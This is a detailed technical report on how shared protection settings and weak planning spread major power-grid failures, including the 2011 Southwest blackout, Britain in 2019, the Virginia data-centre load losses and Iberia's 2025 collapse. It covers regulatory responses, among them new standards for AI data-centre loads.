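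The investigators say that nobody was monitoring the 8,000-ampere limit or had recognised what would happen if the scheme operated. Head, an engineer at New York's Consolidated Edison, makes the stronger claim in the presentation *San Diego* that WECC and the state's grid operator, the California ISO, did not know of the scheme. The investigators' narrower statement is safer because they interviewed the people involved.

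The California ISO knew that Path 44 was overloaded. Its alarms used the path's ordinary limit of 2,500 MW, and its staff believed they had 30 minutes to get back below it. They ordered small power stations in San Diego to start, but these needed 10 to 20 minutes. SDG&E estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW of load in about two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. That would have reduced the current on the path by roughly 600 amperes, to about 8,100 at the end, so SDG&E would probably have had to disconnect somewhat more. Ten minutes passed between the loss of the Coachella Valley transformers and the separation, which might have been enough time if operators had known the real limit.

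### What would have happened without the separation

According to the simulations, San Diego and Baja California would have kept their power if the San Onofre scheme had not operated. Some equipment near the plant would have been slightly overloaded, but voltages in San Diego would have stayed acceptable. Imperial would still have collapsed. The investigators count Yuma among the survivors in one place and among the collapsed areas in another.

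This conclusion is fairly well supported. The investigators' model matched the measured flow on Path 44 to within about 1 per cent in the two comparisons they tabulated, and it followed the recordings closely until the scheme acted. About 2.5 million of the 2.7 million customers who lost power were in San Diego and Baja California.

The model was much less accurate after the separation. The island had lost about 3,400 MW of imports, and under-frequency load shedding disconnected about 3,800 MW of load in little more than a second. That should have been enough, but Mexican generators producing about 590 MW tripped during the shedding, leaving the island about 200 MW short. Relays then disconnected another 570 MW of generation in San Diego, and by 15:38:38 the whole area had lost power. A later study by SDG&E found that load shedding should have saved its grid, but the study used the standard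 model, which didn't include these generator trips.

Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they were still connected to Edison's grid. The sudden loss of load made their turbines speed up, and the turbine controls tripped them. Edison had not checked whether its separation scheme would cause this.

The investigators also found that, even on an ordinary day, voltage in San Diego could have collapsed if the scheme had operated by mistake while load there was above 3,500 MW. Load had exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, about 10 per cent of the year. The investigators recommended that Edison and the California ISO consider switching the scheme off until they had checked it.

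### What the operators could see

Each organisation was missing some of the information it needed:

| Organisation | What it could not see | State of its tools |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial | The loss of the APS line; it saw only one or two substations beyond its borders | Contingency analysis was running, but nobody had the display open and it had no audible alarm |
| APS | The phase angle across its open line | State estimator and contingency analysis not in operation |
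| WAPA | Which further failures would overload its own grid | State estimator had stopped solving |
| California ISO | The loss of the Coachella Valley transformers | No alarm for the San Onofre scheme |
| CFE, the utility in Baja California | The loss of the APS line | Not described |
| WECC, then the reliability coordinator | How close Path 44 was to the San Onofre threshold | No alarm for the scheme and no synchrophasor data |

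WAPA made its position worse by not reporting the failure. According to a FERC order (2014), WAPA did not tell WECC, the reliability coordinator, that it would need help spotting problems on its own grid. WECC's contingency analysis was working and showed several violations in WAPA's territory, but WECC had no reason to think WAPA couldn't see them itself.

Because the equipment was undamaged, APS told WECC and the California ISO that the line would be back within minutes. But the phase angle between the two ends of the line had grown from 20 to about 72 degrees, and a relay prevented reconnection above 60. Reducing the angle would have required shifting about 1,800 MW of generation from Arizona to Southern California. WECC's operators noticed the loss of the Coachella Valley transformers, but they were waiting for the APS line to return and issued no instructions during the 11 minutes.

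Synchrophasor data existed but played no part in the response. Mahmood Mirheydar, an engineer at FERC, explains in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* that Edison had not finished installing its PMUs. The California ISO had access to measurements from San Onofre and elsewhere, but could not see them in real time in its control room. According to NERC, the data later allowed investigators to verify the sequence of events in six days of meetings.

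Mirheydar doubts that PMUs would have prevented the blackout, because they cannot show that a grid has stopped meeting the N-1 rule, and because the first line tripped after a switching error, with no growing stress to detect beforehand. Both points are right, but they concern the period before the line tripped at 15:27:39. Afterwards, PMUs at the two ends of the line could have shown APS that reconnecting it would take time. They would have helped less with the San Onofre scheme, because the California ISO was already watching the flow on Path 44 but comparing it with the wrong limit.

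### Protection or planning

Both schemes acted at the settings their owners had chosen, and neither had a faulty relay. The harm came from their interaction. The S Line scheme cut the flow into Imperial, which pushed the current between two grids further above the San Onofre scheme's threshold. The San Onofre scheme separated those grids when the current stayed too high. Testing each scheme separately would not have revealed this interaction.

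FERC later treated the lack of coordination as a violation. Energy Policy Update's *FERC settles 3rd Southwest blackout case* (2014) reports that Edison settled over its failure to coordinate the San Onofre scheme adequately. In its order on that settlement, FERC (2014) says the scheme's operation contributed to the loss of the nuclear units and eventually resulted in the blackout of San Diego and Baja California.

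The investigators nevertheless put more weight on poor planning and on operators' limited view of the grid. APS did no studies for the following day and relied on a manual and on seasonal studies. Imperial was supposed to do a study every day but averaged no more than two a week between April and October. For 8 September it apparently reused an old one, based on a summer model with over 1,000 MW more generation in the area than was available. That study did not show that losing the APS line would trip the Coachella Valley transformers.

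Better planning could have stopped the cascade at its first step. In one simulation, the investigators added 600 MW of generation near the Imperial Valley substation and removed the same amount in Arizona. Losing the APS line then loaded the Coachella Valley transformers to 111 per cent of their normal rating, below the 127 per cent at which they tripped. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, Imperial's contingency analysis also showed that losing one of the transformers would overload and trip the other. The operator did not see this result, and the investigators found no sign that he would have acted on it, because Imperial normally waited for the first failure before responding.

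Planning was therefore the more important failure, in that correcting it would have protected every area, including Imperial. The uncoordinated schemes explain why a collapse in the desert also blacked out San Diego. The two explanations overlap, because studying the schemes together was part of the planners' job. Correcting the generation figures alone could have prevented this cascade, but a model without the San Onofre scheme would still have shown San Diego surviving other overloads on Path 44 that would actually have cut it off.

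## Devices that disconnect together: California 2016, Great Britain 2019 and Virginia 2024

The schemes that interacted in 2011 were few, and each had an owner who could have studied it. Solar plants, small generators and data centres are harder to study, because many devices with different owners can contain the same software or settings. A single short circuit can then make them all disconnect at once, even if relays clear it correctly in less than a tenth of a second. Three events show how this happens:

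| | California, 16 August 2016 | Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | Virginia, 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | Short circuit during a wildfire | Lightning strike on a line | Failed lightning arrester on a line |
| Time to clear it | 0.042 s | Under 0.08 s | 0.042 s |
| What disconnected | Solar plants | Small generators and two large power stations | Data centres |
| Main shared setting | Trip at once at 57 Hz | Trip if frequency changes by more than 0.125 Hz per second | Move to backup power after three voltage dips in a minute |
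| Power involved | 1,178 MW | About 1,500 MW, later at least 1,990 MW | About 1,500 MW |
| Time taken | A fraction of a second | About a second, then just over a minute | 16 seconds to the main drop |

### California: a false frequency reading

A solar panel produces direct current, which an inverter converts into alternating current synchronized with the grid. An inverter has no heavy rotor, and software controls when it feeds in power and when it stops.

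On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of major transmission lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits that day. At 11:45 one of these, between two wires of a 500-kilovolt line, caused solar plants over a wide area to stop producing power, though none had lost its connection to the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz, but the Western Interconnection's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

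The inverters calculated frequency from how fast the voltage's phase angle was changing, and a short circuit makes that angle jump. If it jumps by *J* degrees within *T* seconds, the apparent frequency changes by

*J*/(360*T*).

A backward phase jump of 11 degrees looks like a drop from 60 to 57 Hz when frequency is measured over 10 milliseconds. Averaged over five seconds, the same jump would change the reading by only 0.006 Hz. The inverters tripped on the false reading after 10 milliseconds, before it could clear.

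About another 450 MW was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had fallen below 90 per cent of normal. They resumed once the voltage recovered, but took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying about 100 MW more tripped on their own overcurrent protection, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

The 57 Hz setting came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard PRC-024-2, which had taken effect on 1 June. The standard defines a range of frequencies in which generators must stay connected. Its table had the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz, which meant that generators were allowed to trip immediately at that frequency, but many manufacturers read it as a requirement.

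Certification made the problem worse because the US electrical code required solar developers to buy inverters that had passed a test designed for small generators on local lines. Such generators are supposed to disconnect quickly so that they don't keep a line live after it is cut off from the grid. Developers of large solar plants therefore had to install equipment certified to rules that conflicted with those for the transmission grid.

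Little seems to have been known about the problem before the fire. Once Southern California Edison and the California ISO knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between that August and the following May. They may have missed some, because SCADA readings arrived only about every four seconds. The grid handled the loss of 1,178 MW easily, but NERC's simulations indicated that one fault could lower the voltage below 90 per cent at inverters producing about 7,200 MW in total.

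### Great Britain: a known weakness

British engineers already knew about the setting that mattered most in 2019. Small generators on local networks have loss-of-mains protection, which is meant to shut them down if their part of the network becomes separated from the grid. Older versions detect separation by a sudden shift in the voltage's angle or a rapid change in frequency, but both can also occur when the local network is still connected.

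At 16:52 on 9 August, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, sets out the losses that followed:

| Time after the strike | What was lost | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a second | Small generators, on the angle shift | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Within a second | Most of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
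| About 1 second | A steam turbine at the Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Just afterwards | Small generators, on the rate of change of frequency | At least 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| Over the next minute | Unexplained change in supply or demand | 100 MW | 1,581 MW |
| About a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,791 MW |
| Soon afterwards | Small generators that tripped at 49 Hz | About 200 MW | 1,991 MW |

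The rate-of-change setting was 0.125 Hz per second. The formula that South Australia's scheme uses to estimate a sudden loss of power can be turned round to give the rate at which frequency falls:

*r* = *f*₀Δ*P*/(2*E*).

The system operator, National Grid ESO, estimated the energy stored in the rotors, *E*, at about 220,000 megawatt-seconds. With that much stored energy, a loss of 1,131 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.129 Hz per second, just over the limit. Without the first 150 MW of small generators, the loss would have been 981 MW and the rate 0.111 Hz per second, under the limit. This rough calculation suggests that losing the first group of small generators may have pushed the rate past the limit at which the second group disconnected.

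National Grid ESO was holding enough backup power for a loss of 1,000 MW, the level its security standard required. It normally held no backup for small generators that might trip on an angle shift, except in bad weather or when it considered the extra backup economic. Ofgem found that a different plausible fault that day, near Saltend in the north-east of England, would have caused a loss of at least 1,600 MW.

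Ofgem had banned angle-shift protection for new generators in February 2018. A programme was under way to raise the rate-of-change limit on existing generators to 1 Hz per second for most types. At that setting and with the same stored energy, a sudden loss of about 8,800 MW would be needed to trip them.

The wind farm's owners also had some warning. Simulations had shown problems with Hornsea 1's voltage control at its full planned output of 1,200 MW, though not at the 799 MW it was producing. About ten minutes before the lightning strike, the control system had become unstable but had not shut anything down. A software update was due on 13 August, but the operator installed it early, on the day after the power cut.

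### Load shedding and the trains

The frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding disconnected 892 MW of demand, or about 1.15 million customers. The frequency began to recover within 0.2 seconds and was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

The scheme worked, but with less margin than 892 MW of disconnections should have provided. Demand on the high-voltage grid fell by only 350 MW, which implies that some 550 MW of small generation was lost at about the same time. Ofgem did not know why. Current News' *Blackout investigation* reports Ofgem's estimate that 1,300 to 1,500 MW of small generation was lost during the whole event, about as much as Hornsea 1 and Little Barford lost together.

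The worst disruption was on the railways, and another shared setting caused it. Twenty-nine trains of two related types shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although load shedding had not cut off their power supply. The rail standard gave 47 Hz as the lower operating limit but required normal operation only between 49 and 51 Hz, and the trains' protection followed the narrower range. Drivers could restart some trains, but 22 needed a technician to restart them. Train companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

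### Could Britain have avoided load shedding?

MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, simulated the event and closely matched the measured frequency. They estimate that at least 580 MW of small generation tripped on loss-of-mains protection in the first second or so. If these generators had already been using the new settings, the grid could have avoided load shedding.

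Companies paid or required to supply backup power within ten seconds delivered 17 per cent less than they should have. The simulation indicates that fuller delivery could have prevented load shedding, but Ofgem believed it would not have been enough.

The simulation is probably the better guide. A 17 per cent shortfall on the 1,022 MW of fast response is about 174 MW, and the frequency recovered almost as soon as load shedding had reduced demand on the grid by 350 MW. More backup power might also have kept the frequency above 49 Hz, the level at which a further 200 MW of small generators tripped. In either case, the settings were the more serious weakness, because they increased the loss when the grid was already short of power.

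### Virginia: three dips in a minute

Data centres depend on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches computers to batteries or a flywheel as soon as the grid voltage drops. Many UPS systems return to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. But some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power until someone switches them back by hand.

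On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Relays cleared the fault. Equipment at the two ends of the line then tried to reconnect it, as utilities commonly do because most faults are temporary. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the six dips began at these times:

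| Dip | Seconds after the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 76.2 |
| 6 | 81.7 |

About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres. If the reconnecting equipment had waited more than a minute after the second dip and again after the fourth, no 60-second period would have contained three dips. The reconnection sequence and the dip counters each made sense on their own, but their combination caused the problem.

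If the Eastern Interconnection were as stiff as it was in 2003, losing 1,500 MW of demand should raise the frequency by 0.047 Hz. The recorded peak was 60.047 Hz. Local voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. No other customers lost power.

NERC had seen similar losses from cryptocurrency mines and from oil and gas sites on other interconnections, but the Virginia operators were unprepared for a loss of this size. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a later NERC review of 26 similar events in Texas from January 2023 to September 2025, in which cryptocurrency mines dropped between 17 and 95 per cent of their demand within milliseconds of a fault.

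### A larger repeat

Data centres in the same area again dropped about 1,500 MW in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia led to a much larger loss. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid at first. This raised the voltage enough that a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, also disconnected. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW.

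This event is more worrying than the one in 2024 because it had a second wave. When the first group disconnected, it caused a disturbance that made the second group disconnect, so this was a small cascade. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and restored the balance within nine minutes. A grid with less spare capacity to absorb reactive power might have had a third wave.

### Why tests and models missed these responses

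Tests usually check whether a single device does what its owner needs. A data centre passes if its computers keep running, as they did in Virginia. POWER Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. The certified solar inverters had also passed their tests. Manufacturers exposed the inverters' false frequency readings by playing recordings of the real fault into them.

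Large British power stations were required to stay connected during faults, but testing whether they could relied heavily on their owners. National Grid ESO largely accepted the Hornsea 1 wind farm's own certification, and did not fully understand how the farm's onshore and offshore controls interacted. It also accepted the assurance of Little Barford's owner that a major refurbishment had not affected the plant's ability to stay connected.

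Grid models often represented thousands of devices as one block whose power changed smoothly with voltage or frequency. That works for a mixture of ordinary motors and heaters, but not for devices with a common threshold, which disconnect together. Planners can model this only if they know the settings, which owners often had no duty to disclose. In Britain, neither the system operator nor the local network companies could see the output of most small generators in real time.

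NERC found the same gap for data centres. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC has analysed numerous sudden losses of computing demand since 2022 that planning studies had not predicted. To predict the main loss in Virginia, a planner would have had to simulate several voltage dips rather than one, and include the counter in the UPS model.

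### Many copies with the same fault

A grid with 1,000 small generators seems safer than one with a single large generator, because the small ones are unlikely to fail together. This is true only if their failures are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 inverters produces 1 MW and has a 1 per cent chance of tripping wrongly during a fault. The average loss is 10 MW. If the inverters fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the loss typically strays from the average, is

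√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 MW.

If the devices respond independently and the average loss is 10 MW per fault, a loss of even 30 MW would be extremely rare. If a shared setting makes them all respond alike, the average is the same, but one fault in 100 causes a loss of 1,000 MW and the rest cause none.

Real devices fall between these extremes. If *N* devices of 1 MW each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the loss is

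*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to about 32 MW. Splitting the same capacity among 10,000 smaller inverters would reduce the standard deviation to 1 MW if they disconnected independently, but would leave it almost unchanged at a correlation of 0.1. More copies therefore add little protection, for the same reason that identical channels add little to a protection scheme. Similarly, a thousand AI agents built on one model could share its errors.

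Shared settings also undermine N-1 security. In Britain on 9 August 2019, the largest loss that operators had to cover was a group of power stations exporting 969 MW. The small generators that disconnected during the event together produced more than that, but nobody had counted them as one element.

Engineers can reduce this risk by giving devices different thresholds or delays, so that a disturbance disconnects only some of them at once. Load-shedding schemes already do this with their frequency steps. Regulators have mostly chosen ride-through rules instead, which require devices to stay connected during disturbances up to a specified depth and length. These rules make simultaneous disconnection much rarer but do not rule it out. If owners set their equipment to barely meet the rules, a disturbance slightly beyond the limits could still disconnect all of it.

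### Ride-through for solar and wind plants

After the Blue Cut fire, the California ISO and the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to delay the inverters' low-frequency trips by five seconds and their high-frequency trips by two. The delay is a cheap and convincing remedy for false frequency readings, which last only a fraction of a second, but it does nothing for inverters that pause when voltage is low. One manufacturer estimated that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop pausing, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

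Large losses continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes one during another California wildfire in October 2017. In May 2021 Texas lost over 1,100 MW of solar output, and NERC (2021) found affected plants up to 200 miles from the fault. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* analyses four events between March and June 2024, the largest of which removed 1,046 MW. Relays had correctly cleared every initial fault.

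Inverters can disconnect for many reasons that the five-second delay doesn't address, so these events don't show that it failed. But they show that fixing one setting after each event, mostly through voluntary guidance, was too slow for an industry that was constantly building new plants. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a full set of mandatory standards for inverter-based plants. The second group of these standards, which covers modelling, reached FERC in November 2025, more than nine years after the fire (FERC 2026).

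One of the new standards, PRC-029-1, sets ride-through requirements. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a draft revision that would exempt some plants connected by direct-current links from part of the rule on repeated voltage dips. The equipment that absorbs these plants' surplus energy during a dip heats up and needs time to cool. A plant's limit on repeated dips can therefore be physical or a cautious software setting, and a rule has to distinguish the two.

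### Rules for data centres

NERC had no authority over data centres in 2024, because they were customers, not registered grid companies. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how utilities should connect and study large loads. The replies showed that most utilities lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry*, which sets out seven actions for planners and grid operators.

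Several of these recommendations address the gaps in Virginia. Planners should obtain each data centre's UPS and protection settings, include them in their models, and treat a change of settings as a reason for a new study. Utilities should install fault recorders and, where possible, test a site by raising and lowering its voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. That test is useful but milder than the Virginia event, in which voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

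Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and answer questions about it, although some press reports described the actions as mandatory. Binding rules began with FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit its first standards. FERC issued the order on 16 July, six days before data centres in Virginia dropped 3,800 MW.

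*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's May alert had mentioned lower thresholds for registering such loads, 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher limits spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, but 30 data centres of 49 MW with the same voltage-dip counter could disconnect about as much demand as Virginia lost in 2024. The transformers that spread the Arizona cascade in 2011 were also just below a 100-kilovolt cut-off.

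NERC and PJM had both submitted proposals to FERC by early December (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards cover models, studies and connection requirements. They don't specify how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must survive. According to NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026), engineers still have to decide whether such limits should be the same everywhere or vary by region. PJM expects the limits in 2027.

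Regional operators are developing their own requirements. Texas already has ride-through requirements for computing loads and requires detailed models to check them, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). MISO has proposed extra requirements for large sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, according to Howland's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (2026). PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) puts sites that began connection studies or signed agreements before November 2026 in a separate transition category. How strictly PJM treats those sites matters a great deal because the data centres that caused the three Virginia events were already running.

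It is too early to judge whether these rules work. Adding the settings to planning models is a sensible first step and would probably have revealed the risk in Virginia, but it would not have kept the data centres connected. Until ride-through limits take effect, utilities can space out their attempts to reconnect a line and persuade data-centre owners to relax their dip counters.

### Swings from AI training

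Data centres can also disturb a grid without disconnecting from it. Training a large AI model keeps thousands of processors working in step. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so a whole site's demand can rise and fall every few seconds or faster. The processors' shared schedule causes these swings, even when there is no fault on the grid.

Certrec, a compliance consultancy, lists cyclical changes in demand and rapid variation within a minute among the risks behind NERC's 2025 alert (*NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*). Davis (2026), in *Compliance Update*, says NERC issued its 2026 alert after observing sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations" that left little or no time to respond. The 2026 alert gives no measurements of swings in demand from AI training, so their present size is much less certain than the size of the disconnections.

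The Florida turbine's 200 MW swings every four seconds spread as far as New England in 2019. A training site could have a similar effect if its demand varied by the same amount and at the same rhythm in a similarly sensitive part of the grid. Its owner could reduce the risk by smoothing demand with batteries or changing the rhythm of the computation.

In its alert, NERC asks planners to find out whether a site will be used for AI training and to study it again if its use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. NERC also asks for the maximum rate, in megawatts per minute, at which the site's demand can change. If the owner calculates this rate from one-minute averages, it could leave out rapid swings. A site that alternates between 100 and 300 MW every two seconds would appear to draw a steady 200 MW.

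## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a collapse that automatic defences did not stop

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. Operators had stopped two oscillations in the half hour before, but their measures raised the voltage. Groups of solar and wind plants then disconnected one after another, and each loss raised the voltage further for the plants that remained. Load shedding operated as designed but could not prevent the collapse.

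ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the event Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and about 12 in Portugal.

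### The grid that morning

The day was mild and sunny, and wind and solar plants supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Most of them were in the south-west, so their power had to travel long distances. By Bialek's count, only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage, and few of them were in the south-west. A conventional generator can absorb more or less reactive power within a fraction of a second by changing the current in its rotor, but this mainly helps the area around it. One plant that should have been helping became unavailable the day before, and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, did not replace it in time.

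Accounts differ on the grid's condition before the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the panel's findings, says voltages were mostly within bounds but had become more variable since about 9:00. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes a grid already under stress, with voltages in the emergency range in many places. Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mostly on lines and on shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies with a stake in who is blamed, paid for EPRI's review.

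The two accounts probably differ partly because Spain's voltage limits are unusually wide. Its rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the limit in Portugal is 420. A reading of 425 kilovolts could therefore be acceptable under Spain's rules but too high under Portugal's.

### Two oscillations

The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted four to five minutes at 0.63 Hz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. It was strongest in Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to the power electronics of a plant in southern Spain, which makes it a forced oscillation. The second ran from 12:19 to about 12:21 at 0.2 Hz, or one swing every five seconds. This was a well-known natural mode in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe. Synchrophasors across the continent recorded both oscillations.

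Operators in Spain and France followed a protocol they had agreed beforehand. They reduced Spain's exports to France and switched in lines that had been out of service (eleven according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, ten according to Bialek). The voltage dipped during the swings, so they also disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it.

More lines reduce the reactance between the regions, smaller exports reduce the angle, and fewer reactors raise the voltages. All three make the connection stiffer, which usually improves damping.

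Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report from archived synchrophasor data that damping rose from near zero to about 6 per cent for the 0.63 Hz swing and about 4 per cent for the 0.2 Hz swing. The rise at 0.2 Hz is good evidence that the measures worked. The rise at 0.63 Hz is harder to interpret, because a forced oscillation looks undamped for as long as something drives it. If the faulty plant stopped driving that swing at about 12:07, the damping estimate would have risen even without the new lines.

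EPRI is more critical and calls the measures relatively ineffective because it found damping close to zero during both oscillations. But damping measured during an oscillation is weak evidence of how the oscillation ended. EPRI argues more convincingly that starting generators with stabilising controls generally damps such swings better than switching in lines. Starting such generators would also have added voltage control. Gas plants were too slow to start, and EPRI notes that the public reports don't discuss why operators didn't use hydroelectric plants.

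### Why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage

A transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its wires act as a long capacitor, which produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage. The magnetic field around them consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. Leaving out resistance, the balance is approximately

*Q* = *BV*² − *XP*²/*V*²,

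where *B* measures the line's capacitance, *V* is the voltage and *P* is the power that the line carries. The voltage changes little from hour to hour, so the first term is nearly constant, while the second shrinks quickly as the line carries less.

Suppose a 400-kilovolt line has a reactance of 30 ohms and its capacitance produces 60 Mvar. Operators can add a second identical line beside it, reduce the transfer from 800 to 600 MW, or do both:

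| Lines and total transfer | Produced | Consumed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 800 MW | 60 Mvar | 120 Mvar | −60 Mvar |
| One line, 600 MW | 60 Mvar | 68 Mvar | −8 Mvar |
| Two lines, 800 MW | 120 Mvar | 60 Mvar | +60 Mvar |
| Two lines, 600 MW | 120 Mvar | 34 Mvar | +86 Mvar |

Together, the two measures turn a single line that lowered the voltage into a pair that raises it, a change of 146 Mvar. Disconnecting reactors adds to the surplus of reactive power. By contrast, operators often disconnect lines on nights when demand is low to keep the voltage down.

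Operators reconnected some reactors after the swings, and by 12:32, ten minutes after the second oscillation, the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts. The measures taken to damp the swings therefore reduced the grid's safety margin but did not start the collapse by themselves. Bialek gives more weight to the interaction between damping and voltage, while the panel treats ineffective voltage control as the main problem. The ten quiet minutes favour the panel's view, since better voltage control could have dealt with the surplus whatever its origin.

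At about 12:26, according to Enlit World, Red Eléctrica ordered another conventional plant in the south to start. Starting it would have taken an hour and a half.

### Generators that did not absorb enough

Most large wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power was always the same fraction of their real power, whatever the voltage. In Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, the rule for such a plant is

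*Q* = *P* tan(arccos *pf*),

where *pf* is the power factor. At 0.98, a common value, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it produces. If it cuts its output by 500 MW, it stops absorbing about 100 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. The inverters in these plants could have controlled voltage, but the rules did not ask them to. Portugal required this of its renewable plants above 1 MW and had no voltage trouble of its own before Spain's grid collapsed.

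The rules for conventional plants dated from 2000. Each generator above 30 MW had to use the voltage at its connection point to calculate how much reactive power to absorb. It passed if 9 of the 12 samples taken in an hour, or 75 per cent, met the requirement. The rules set no response time, and plants faced no penalty for falling short. On the morning of 28 April, several large generators missed the 75 per cent mark.

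Shunt reactors could have absorbed much of the rest, but people had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Bialek says about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event | Power involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
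| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Local networks draw more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip at two substations | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
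| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the collapse is complete | |

The first item was an ordinary change in output that removed about 100 Mvar of absorption within 48 seconds. Power Magazine reports that changes in market schedules can make plants adjust their output quickly, and that plants with a fixed power factor had no limit on how quickly they could do so.

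The Granada transformer disconnected while the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the stricter European limit. The protection was responding to the voltage on the plants' side, which can be too high when the main grid's is not. A transformer adjusts the ratio between its two sides with a mechanical switch that typically waits 30 to 120 seconds before each step. A transformer set to give 235 kilovolts on the lower side when the upper side is at 400 would give 245.5 if the upper side rose to 417.9 before the switch moved. That is just above Spain's limit of 245 for that part of the grid. Red Eléctrica's screens could therefore show a normal voltage on the main grid while a plant behind a transformer was about to trip.

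Bialek says that the main grid stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, so all three large groups of trips happened within Spain's permitted range. But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a reading of 435.4 kilovolts at one of two substations that tripped about 19 seconds after Granada. The panel cautioned that the trip may have affected that reading, because of how PMUs calculate and time-stamp measurements.

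Some plants clearly disconnected too early, because their owners had set the protection below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Others had little margin, because Spanish rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and the grid itself could run at up to 435. The panel could not establish why most of the 928 MW tripped. pv magazine reports that several owners said they had no fault records, and that local network companies had no production data for units below 1 MW.

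### How each trip raised the voltage

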